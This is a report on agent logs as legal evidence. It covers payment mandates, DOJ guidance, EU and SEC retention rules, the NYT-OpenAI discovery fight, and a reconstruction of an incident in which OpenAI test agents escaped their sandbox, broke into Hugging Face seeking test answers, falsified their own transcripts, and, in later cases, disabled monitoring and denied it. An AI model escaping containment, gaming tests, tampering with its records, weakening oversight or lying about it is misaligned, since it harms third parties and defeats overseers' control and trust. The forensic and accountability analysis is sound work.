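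The signature also doesn't show that she read the mandate. Contract law usually holds people to what they sign, whether or not they read it, so this may not help her against the merchant. It matters more if she claims that the provider's screen misled her. In one of AP2's examples, the text for the confirmation screen and the mandates are separate parts of the same request, so the provider should keep both. Price limits are also easy to misstate. They are supposed to be in cents, so $500 is 50000, but the documentation's example gives a maximum of 100.50.

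If the consultant had asked for "a good market report", the agent would have had to turn that into a list of products for her to sign. The mandate would prove that the report was on the list. A court would need her original instruction and the agent's search results to judge whether the agent had chosen the list sensibly.

An attacker can also manipulate an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document that it reads, which is called prompt injection. AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent this, so they rely on the user's limits to cap the loss. If hidden text led the agent to buy a useless report for $490, every signature would still be valid. The agent's trace might reveal the manipulation if it included a copy of the page. A merchant that planted the text could hardly enforce the sale. If someone else planted it, article 8 would help the consultant only if the merchant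 knew, or should have known, that she did not expect the purchase.

A signature doesn't prove that the signer was allowed to spend a firm's money. A trainee's fingerprint is good evidence that the trainee approved a purchase, but the firm still needs a record of who may approve purchases and up to what amount.

Professional firms' agents may also agree to terms other than price. AP2 has no standard mandate for this, but others can define new ones. A firm could let its agent accept a supplier's terms only if the supplier's liability cap is at least $1 million. The supplier's software would have to check this condition before accepting the deal, or the condition would be just another private instruction to the agent.

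## OpenAI's July 2026 agent incident: reconstructing events from agent records

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment, coordinated through an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Signed payment mandates work best when each agent has its own key and keeps to its task, and neither was true of these agents. Few professional firms will face anything like this incident, but the investigations show in unusual detail how people can reconstruct agents' actions and where the records were inadequate.

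### Matching two companies' records

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had worked out that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered the system. OpenAI didn't know either, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

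On July 19, an unrelated alert led OpenAI to an account on another company's service where its agents had been storing files, including Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The companies made the connection by comparing records they had collected separately.

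Hugging Face's timeline covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. According to its account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators matched the company's platform logs with agent logs from an outside computer that the agents had taken over. Hugging Face had those agent logs only because it retrieved them while stopping the intrusion. Its summary refers throughout to "the agent", but OpenAI's records later showed that about 700 agents had taken part.

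### Tracing messages to agents

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the records OpenAI gave them: about 1,300 transcripts, each tracing one agent's run and including its reasoning, and a copy of the message board. The board had 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files. When reassembled, the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

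The agents posted under names they had made up, and any agent could use another's name. One agent admitted that it had done so accidentally. On July 13, 19 agents posted public keys and began signing messages, but a signature could show only that a message was signed with the same key as earlier ones. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The investigators therefore tried to trace each message to the action in a transcript that had produced it. For a random sample of 100 messages, an AI model found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That claim is slightly too strong, because with a sample of 100 the true figure could be only just above 95%.

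An earlier version of this test had exposed a much bigger gap. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators sampled 15 messages about the attack and could trace only three to an agent in that set. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI then ran a simpler search for every test run that mentioned the board's location, which returned 1,196 transcripts. The investigators did not discover that agents had falsified parts of their own traces until they had this fuller set.

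Lawyers who receive agent logs in discovery could use the same test by picking 50 emails or filings at random and asking for the log entry behind each one. If many have no entry, the other side has probably handed over an incomplete set, even if it searched in good faith.

### Counting participants and timing their actions

The figure of roughly 1,200 agents is close to the number of transcripts from OpenAI's search. Of those transcripts, 1,074 came from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

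To count the agents that joined the attack, the investigators had an AI model read every transcript. It flagged agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something that clearly helped, such as searching the internet for exposed credentials. This produced the count of about 700, for which Wijk and colleagues give no margin of error. An agent that only looked for a password counts the same as one that took over a server. The count is good enough to describe the scale of the incident, but a court deciding what one agent did would need to read that agent's transcript.

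The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by asking its computer for the date. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours, and the checks came disproportionately from parts of a run with many clock readings. In the tax example, 11 minutes separated the manager's approval from the agent's change to the return. An estimate of this kind would probably put the two in the right order, but the firm would have to defend it against an expert who could point to the nine-hour error, a dispute that a timestamp on each entry would avoid.

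### Inferring motive

Hugging Face inferred that the agents meant to steal the solutions to their test. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared related to such tests, which is consistent with that inference. OpenAI likewise describes agents looking for solutions online.

Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. An AI model labelled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. It labelled 97 as interested in the scoring software and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scoring for about 60 and the solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully,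 and they believe the two motives were often hard to separate. Their conclusion therefore differs from Hugging Face's mostly in emphasis.

The reasoning also revealed a mistaken belief that investigators could not have found in a log of actions. The agents had found a way to work out the answers to their tasks within hours, but they expected a grader to check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. Reasoning traces can leave out what influenced a model, as the experiments with planted hints showed, but here the same belief appeared in many separate runs and fits the agents' later conduct, which makes little sense without it.

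### False entries and unreliable readers

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false records of what the agent had done. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, such as a command recorded with a result it could not have produced. They couldn't rule out subtler examples, and their search missed some cases that they found by other means.

OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be right if those systems read a different log from the one in the transcripts, but Wijk and colleagues guess that a grader would have used transcripts like theirs. OpenAI could settle this by releasing both logs for one of the 96 runs. A single run may leave several logs, some of which the agent may have been able to change, so anyone who offers an agent's log in court should expect to be asked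 which log it is.

The copy of the message board is also weaker evidence because OpenAI made it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and never saw them succeed, but the investigators had no transcripts from the last week before the copy. They also saw almost nothing from before July 6, when OpenAI replaced the system and cleared an earlier board. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old system's storage first, as anyone repairing a system after an incident should.

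The transcripts were each so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, to read them. Its analysis often took the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a temporary diagnostic, and Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but weren't confident they would have caught one.

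Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model made by another company, because commercial models had refused to process the attack commands. It ran the model on its own computers to avoid sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. Experts in a lawsuit should probably also avoid using a model to investigate itself, and should read the decisive passages themselves.

### Limits on the outside investigation

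OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates. This scope excluded the agents' behaviour in training since May, most of their activity against OpenAI's own systems, and how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the main model, so the investigators couldn't run it to test how it would behave if given the same task again.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report, and it limited them to thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning. They state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that wanting companies to keep inviting outside researchers affected some of their drafting decisions.

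The three published accounts partly depend on one another. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, according to Fortune (2026), and drew on the outside investigation for its own report, so their agreement is weaker corroboration than three separate inquiries would provide. The Decoder reports that METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. A court-appointed expert would be in a stronger position than the METR team, because the company under investigation could not edit the expert's report.

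### An agent that denied what it had done

In October 2026, OpenAI described two newer cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). OpenAI suggested the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it.

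The case is much smaller than the Hugging Face break-in but closer to what a professional firm might see. If the manager in the tax example had asked the agent whether it had changed the return after she approved it, and it had answered no, she might well have told the client that the filing was correct. Comparing the two hashes would have revealed the change in seconds. A firm shouldn't repeat an agent's answer to a client, an insurer or a court without checking it against a log that the agent can't change. That log should also record any change to the monitoring settings, and who or what made it.

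### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Each side in a breach like this has only part of the evidence. The owner of a portal can log which pages a visitor opened but may be unable to tell that the visitor was an agent or who ran it, while the company that ran the agent has its trace. If the owner keeps access logs for only 90 days and is warned after three months, the logs may already have been deleted, and no one could compare them with the trace.

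Australia's data-breach law generally makes the organisation that holds personal information responsible for telling the people affected, which it can't do unless it knows about the breach. The company whose agent caused the breach should therefore tell the system's owner as soon as it finds out, and send the times, the accounts used and a list of what the agent opened. A professional firm could promise this in its engagement letter, on the model of the 24-hour notice that Australian consultants must give about harmful code. The promise would protect only the client, but an agent may just as easily enter the system of someone who has no contract with the firm.

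### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI*). If the state's ban on the autonomy defence applies to these claims, OpenAI can't avoid liability by arguing that the agents acted on their own, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what they did.

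OpenAI's report already describes several warnings. The last column of this table suggests what the state might ask for in discovery.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Records that would show who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The team's messages, and the names of those it told |
| June 27 | Responders traced an alert to the hacking test and a message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | The alert, the incident ticket and the reasons for the advice |
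| July 5 | Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal server | The incident report and its recipients |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed the tests after making fixes | The approval, and what the approver had read |

The July 7 approval may be the most important of these records. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the message board's significance at the time. However, the responders had known about a board since June 27, and courts often treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it was surprised if the approver had read the June ticket, and the state could argue that safeguards had failed if the ticket never reached the approver.

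OpenAI also found that agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, two months before the break-in. The state will want to know when anyone at OpenAI first read the traces of that activity. An unread warning in a log is weaker evidence of foreseeability than one an engineer discussed with a manager, though it may support an argument that OpenAI should have been reading its logs.

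In its defence, OpenAI can point out that the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws. It calls the incident the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". But foreseeability usually depends on the general kind of harm rather than its exact mechanism, and agents had already escaped their restrictions in June. OpenAI's better argument is that misusing an internal server is very different from breaking into another company.

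OpenAI reports that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. California courts generally don't accept later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, so records from before July would be more useful to the state, such as any proposal to monitor these tests and the reasons for not adopting it.

### A firm with fewer resources

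The outside investigators used about $400,000 of computing, at list prices, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each. At the same rate, reconstructing a job that involved 12 agents would cost about $3,700, though a professional firm's transcripts would usually be much shorter. Checking the results would cost more than the computing, because somebody who understands the work has to read the important passages.

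A small firm would struggle mainly because of missing records. The outside investigators could estimate the missing times because they had nearly complete traces for almost every agent on the message board, and AI to help write the software. According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Hugging Face found it impractical to reconstruct the 17,600 actions by hand and used AI to analyse its logs instead. Neither approach would help much if a firm had only a finished report and part of a chat history.

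Some of the missing information is easy to record at the time. OpenAI had given many test runs the same login, which it withdrew from new runs in early July. A firm can give each agent its own login from the start and make sure its software records the time of every action. When an alert comes in, whoever decides to let the agent carry on can write two lines explaining why.

The firm can then test its records once a quarter. Someone could pick 20 emails or filings that agents sent to clients or authorities and try to trace each one to a log entry, a time and an approval, which might take an afternoon. If three of the 20 can't be traced, the firm can ask its software supplier to fix the gap before a client complains.

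## The US Justice Department's December 2026 guidance and laws that require logs

On December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company under investigation has records that "permit a reliable account" of what its AI did and what people told it to do. A firm that tests its records every quarter would be well prepared for that question. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to keep such records. Some laws do, but they mostly apply to particular industries, and they often require records to be kept for less time than a client has to sue.

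### The Attorney General's memorandum

The guidance is for companies that develop, deploy or use what the Department of Justice (2026) calls Super Intelligence, or SI. In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that name instead of "artificial intelligence" as far as the law permits. According to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026), a footnote ties the name to an existing legal definition of AI that is broad enough to include many ordinary office tools. The guidance therefore applies to an accounting firm's invoice-reading software as well as to the most advanced models. Blanche issued the guidance with a task force that the department formed in November to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

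Prosecutors already consider a company's compliance programme, its system for preventing and detecting crime, when they decide whether to charge the company. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations* sets no presumption for or against charging. The programme can also affect the penalty and the terms of any settlement. Under the department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), prosecutors judge the programme as it stood at the time of the offence and at the time of the charging decision. A firm that fixes its logging after an incident may therefore get some credit, but it can't recover log entries that its software didn't create.

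The memorandum's first principle is that using AI "does not change the elements of an offense". An AI system's unexpected behaviour doesn't by itself make a company guilty, and handing a task to an agent doesn't protect the company. In the tax example, the sub-agent's unnoticed swap of two digits would not be a tax crime, because US tax crimes generally require someone to act wilfully. If the manager had seen an alert that the deduction didn't match the invoice and let the agent file anyway, the record of that alert could be the main evidence against her.

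A footnote also cites the False Claims Act, a civil law under which the government and whistleblowers can sue companies that make false claims for public money. The act could apply to a consultant that knowingly billed an agency for human review that nobody did.

Under the second principle, weak controls do not necessarily prove criminal intent, with exceptions for a few laws, such as the Bank Secrecy Act on money laundering. A crime also does not necessarily prove that the controls were weak. The third principle repeats the department's usual questions about whether a programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice.

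Under the fourth principle, which covers delegated work, prosecutors should examine what the company let the agent do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks. Neither technical permissions nor an instruction to "follow the law" is enough by itself. The tax firm's agent had permission to file, but nothing stopped it from changing a return after the manager had approved it. A prosecutor would want to know who decided this was acceptable.

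According to the memorandum, as quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), detecting a problem in time to fix and report it "can strongly support" a finding that the programme worked. A log that nobody reads until a client complains will do little to support that finding.

### Rebuilding what an agent did

Under the fifth principle, prosecutors are to test whether records permit a reliable account of human instructions, decisions, warnings and actions, and of what the AI did. Warnings are easy to overlook, because an agent's trace may contain an alert without showing who read it. In the OpenAI incident, the June 27 ticket and its recipients' names would help show who knew about the message board, but neither would appear in an agent's trace.

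The memorandum's sample questions include whether independent personnel can reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies. This standard resembles the experienced-auditor test for working papers but is harder to meet because much of the evidence may belong to someone else.

Robinson gives the example of an agent that reprices a supplier contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight. The company's agent software may hold the instruction and the list of actions. The email is on the company's mail server and the order is in its accounting system. The supplier has its own copies of the email and the order, and the AI provider may have the prompts and outputs. An investigator has to match these records, which is much easier if each one contains the same order number and an exact time.

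Another sample question is whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. Someone at the company must know how to switch off automatic deletion in each of these systems and be able to do it quickly. If logs are deleted after 30 days and the company takes five weeks to find the setting, it will have lost the earliest entries.

### Zero data retention as a choice

The memorandum gives zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should examine. They should ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks of the work, and whether the company kept other evidence.

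Professional firms have good reason to choose zero data retention, because it keeps clients' secrets off the provider's servers, where a hacker might steal them or another litigant might demand them. But it removes only the provider's copy. The firm can still save each prompt and output on its own systems, which gives it a good answer to both of the prosecutors' questions. If it saves nothing, there may be no record of what its agent was told.

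What is reasonable depends on the task. Few people would expect a law firm to keep every prompt that asked a chatbot to fix punctuation. An agent that files tax returns or moves client money is different, because a mistake can be expensive and may take years to appear. A firm that chooses zero data retention should write down its reasons when it makes that choice, because an explanation dated 2026 will be more persuasive than one its lawyers come up with in 2029. It should also find out which exceptions its provider applies before telling an investigator that no copy exists.

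The law firm Jones Walker rightly points out that companies don't have to keep every prompt or log entry, and that keeping too much creates privacy and security risks. The firm says that whether a company can defend the answer "We no longer have it" depends on what happened beforehand. Prosecutors will probably take a similar approach, but it isn't yet clear how they will treat companies that delete logs to comply with privacy laws.

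### No new duty to keep records

The memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular technology or recordkeeping procedure. The department disclaims any role as a "general regulator" of AI. A client therefore can't sue an accounting firm for failing to follow the memorandum. The client's expert might still cite it as evidence of what records a careful firm would keep, and the firm would reply that it prescribes no method.

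Large companies will probably take the guidance seriously anyway, because a prosecutor's opinion of their controls can affect whether they face charges and how much they pay. Small consultancies have less reason to change, because most bad professional work is careless rather than criminal and won't lead a prosecutor to ask about the records.

Criminal law already limits what a company can delete. Under a federal statute from 2002, anyone who destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years, even if the investigation has not yet begun. Routine deletion under a sensible policy doesn't break that law, but a company might break it by shortening its retention period because an agent has done something embarrassing.

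### Binding rules on logs and other records

Other laws do require particular organisations to keep records that could cover an agent's work.

| Rule | Who must keep what | How long | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk AI systems: automatic logs under their control | A period that suits the system's purpose, at least six months | Automatic recording of events; no set format |
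| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of high-risk AI systems: automatic logs under their control | The same | No set format |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US securities brokers: accounts, orders, business communications and other records | Three or six years for most records | Unalterable storage, or a full audit trail of changes |
| Federal Records Act | US federal agencies: evidence of their decisions and activities | From a short time to permanently, under schedules approved by the National Archives | Any medium |

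US audit firms have their own seven-year rule for working papers.

### The EU AI Act

Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logged events must help people spot risks and monitor the system, but providers mostly decide which ones to log. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where logs must include the time of each use and the people who verified the results, which is close to an approval record.

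Providers must keep the logs for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so a provider and its customer should agree on who stores them.

Deployers must also assign competent people to oversee the system. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart won't prove this. Better evidence would name the reviewer and show what authority they had, when they were supposed to intervene, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A separate international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, may eventually give the logs a common format. ComplexDiscovery reports that the draft went to its final ballot on August 28, 2026.

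None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A hiring agent that a company starts selling in November 2027 might therefore never need to keep these logs. This will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model, which providers often do, counts as a significant change.

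The act will not cover most of the work in this report's examples, even after 2027. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not AI that helps lawyers. The list also normally excludes agents that read supplier contracts or prepare a company's tax return, though it includes a consultant's agent that ranks job applicants.

The six-month minimum is also short compared with the act's time limit for fines. The EU's AI Office can impose fines for the systems it supervises for up to five years after an infringement. A provider that deletes its logs after six months would have to defend itself without them for the remaining four and a half years.

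### Rule 17a-4 and securities brokers

The SEC sets much stricter requirements for brokers. Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep their main accounting records for six years and their business communications for three, along with any approvals of those communications. If an agent emails a customer about a trade, the broker must keep the email just as it would keep one from an employee. It is less clear whether the broker's instruction to the agent is also a business communication.

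From 1997, brokers that stored these records electronically had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since 2023 they have had the option of using ordinary storage if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, including, where applicable, who made it. They must also be able to re-create the original record.

If the accounting firm's storage had met this standard, it would have kept both versions of the tax return and shown that the second replaced the first at 11:41. It might not have shown why, because the rule's audit trail covers changes to a stored record, not the work behind them. The rule also refers to the "individual" who made a change, so the trail may be misleading if an agent uses an employee's login.

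FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, warned in its December 2025 annual oversight report that an agent's many steps can make results hard to trace, and suggested that brokers track agents' actions and decisions. For generative AI more broadly, it suggested storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version the broker used and when. These are only suggestions, but the SEC enforces the underlying recordkeeping rules. Between December 2021 and late 2024, it imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on over 100 firms, mainly for failing to keep messages that staff sent on personal phones and apps such as WhatsApp.

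### Federal officials' prompts

Under the Federal Records Act, a record is information in any form that a US agency makes or receives in its public business and that is worth preserving, for example as evidence of a decision. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, conclude that prompts meet this definition only sometimes. An official who asks a chatbot to shorten an email has probably not created a record. But if an official has an agent rank 400 grant applications and then funds the top 50, the instruction that set the ranking is much more likely to qualify.

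The act also requires agencies to create adequate documentation of their decisions, partly to protect the rights of the people affected. Ramzanali and Mullins warn that agencies that create no records of their AI use "effectively insulate their decisionmaking from oversight". An agency could probably meet this duty with a memo explaining how it used the ranking. The memo would be easier to read than a trace, but an applicant who was ranked 51st would reasonably prefer to see the original prompt.

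The retention period depends on the type of record. Officials can usually delete short-lived working material once they no longer need it, while records of major policy decisions may be permanent. An agency that treats all prompts as working material could therefore delete the few it should have kept.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon give people injured by AI products a stronger way to get the maker's records. It covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

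Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but it must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, so handing over a million lines of raw trace may not satisfy the order.

If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The defendant can rebut this presumption, and the claimant still has to prove the harm. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

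The disclosure duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it excludes a log that the company routinely deleted two years earlier. However, the directive's preamble extends the presumption of defect to products that lack the logging required by law. Once Article 12 of the AI Act takes effect, a high-risk system that can't keep logs could be presumed defective for that reason.

The directive covers products rather than services as such, so professional services fall outside it. Only individuals can claim, and they can recover losses from death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. A client that underpaid its tax or lost a supplier has suffered a purely financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover even if the client is an individual.

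The directive could still matter when bad professional work injures someone. If an engineer uses an agent to calculate the strength of a balcony, and the balcony collapses and injures a tenant, the tenant could use the directive against the company that supplied the agent but would have to sue the engineer under ordinary national law. The European Commission proposed similar disclosure rules for negligence claims involving high-risk AI but withdrew them in 2025. Clients of professional firms therefore depend on national rules, which in much of Europe give them far less access to the other side's documents than US discovery does.

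### Do the logs last as long as the claims?

In the tax example, logs can be deleted long before the deadline to sue. Suppose the accounting firm is in California and its software keeps logs for 180 days. A client in California usually has two years to sue an accountant for negligence. The California Supreme Court held in International Engine Parts v. Feddersen (1995) that, for a claim over a badly prepared tax return, this period starts when the tax authority formally assesses the extra tax.

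| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| April 15, 2027 | The agent files the return with the $84,000 deduction |
| October 12, 2027 | The software deletes the log |
| June 2029 | The tax authority questions the deduction, and the client complains to the firm |
| March 1, 2030 | The tax authority assesses the missing $7,560 |
| March 1, 2032 | The client's deadline to sue |

The software deletes the log more than four years before the deadline and more than two years before the deadline starts to run. The firm's duty to preserve evidence would probably begin with the complaint in June 2029, 20 months after the log is deleted.

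The AI Act's six-month minimum would have kept the log for only three more days. If the firm had kept it for three years, as brokers keep their communications, it would have had the log when the client complained and could have preserved it then. Three years would have been too short if the client had first complained after April 15, 2030. A six-year period would have lasted until April 2033, about a year past the deadline, and the auditors' seven years would have left more time. Even seven years may not be enough if the client first fights the tax bill in court, because that can delay the assessment.

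How long logs need to last also depends on where the client sues. In New York, a client usually has three years to sue after receiving the accountant's work, so a log kept for three years would last just about long enough. In England, the 15-year limit for hidden negligence would run until 2042. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges and six for many tax crimes, so a company that keeps logs for only 180 days could seldom give them the reliable account that Blanche wants.

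In this case, the missing log would probably hurt the firm more than the client, because the client can prove the mistake from the invoice and the filed return. The manager would have lost the only proof that she approved the right figure.

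## The ChatGPT logs in the OpenAI copyright case: the costs of keeping everything

A firm that keeps its agent logs for seven years will usually still have them when a client sues, but other people may be able to get them too. In copyright litigation in New York, a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that ChatGPT users had deleted. It later ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers suing it millions of conversations from people who had nothing to do with the case. Although the case involved chats, courts would apply the same discovery rules to agent logs.

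### The order to stop deleting

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, over the use of its articles to build AI models. Judge Sidney Stein now hears the case together with similar ones from other newspapers and authors, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence. The newspapers want ChatGPT's logs because the logs may show the chatbot reproducing articles.

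OpenAI kept most conversations but deleted some, including those users had asked it to delete. In January 2025, the newspapers asked Wang to order OpenAI to keep everything. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected to a "carte blanche, preserve everything request" and pointed to privacy laws around the world.

Wang changed her mind on May 13. OpenAI still hadn't told her whether it would save this data without an order, and a letter from the newspapers suggested that it had deleted a significant volume of conversations. Wang's *Order* (2025) required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted from then on, even if a user or a privacy law called for deletion. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Order* (2025) of May 16,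 the newspapers alleged that OpenAI had been deleting a significant portion of its consumer logs since the day the Times sued.

The duty to preserve the logs lasted 136 days. On October 9, Wang approved an agreement ending it, which Maatman, Donoho and Ryan describe in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI could resume deleting logs as of September 26, but had to keep those it had already set aside. The agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and required continued preservation for certain accounts.

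Maatman and colleagues conclude that courts won't accept a conflict with privacy law as an excuse for deleting evidence. That is a fair reading of the May order, but Wang had at first refused to order wholesale preservation, and OpenAI hadn't answered her question about a narrower method. A company that offers a workable method early may get a narrower order.

### Twenty million conversations

OpenAI compresses old conversations for storage, and it told the court that nobody could search their text without decompressing them first. The two sides therefore agreed to use a sample. The newspapers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million and eventually accepted 20 million.

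They still disagreed about how much of the sample OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI (2025) wanted to produce only conversations connected to the newspapers' articles. It would find them with search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for the same run of words in two texts. The newspapers and their expert had estimated that such conversations made up 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million, or 200 to 1,200 conversations. Software could classify the rest without anyone reading them.

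In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details, and in December she declined to reconsider. She gave these reasons:

- **Relevance.** Conversations that reproduce articles support the newspapers' claims. The others are relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence because they show what else people do with ChatGPT.
- **Privacy.** Wang accepted that users' concerns were sincere but found three safeguards sufficient, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). These were the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order, which limits how the parties may use confidential evidence.
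- **Proportion.** She considered the burden on OpenAI and its users minimal. OpenAI had been extracting and cleaning the sample since August, so it had already done some of the work.

Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026. He found that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

OpenAI's best objection was that removing names and numbers doesn't make a conversation private. If a user wrote that her company was about to bid for its only Canadian competitor, the message would still reveal the plan and perhaps identify the company. OpenAI also complained that Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its own staff's AI conversations. The Times had claimed a reporter's privilege over those conversations. Most ChatGPT users don't have that privilege, but some are lawyers or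 doctors with privileges of their own, which they had no chance to claim. An accountant who pasted a client's figures into a personal ChatGPT account could have a conversation in the sample and never find out.

Wang's reasoning is stronger on relevance. Under OpenAI's proposal, the newspapers would have depended on its searches, and n-gram matching misses close paraphrases of an article. Shell has a similar complaint about the filter in Equilon. But the newspapers could have tested OpenAI's searches on a much smaller random sample, which would have exposed fewer people.

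### Where the case stands

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to block the copying of protected text. She put off deciding whether to sanction the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The newspapers filed a new sanctions motion on July 9. They accuse OpenAI of deleting conversations and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for the newspapers' content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that they learned of the tools when they questioned an OpenAI witness a second time. OpenAI replied in August that the newspapers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted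 an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026).

The motion appears undecided. In early November, the publishers were also waiting for a ruling on whether the court could decide the case without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

### Rule 37(e)

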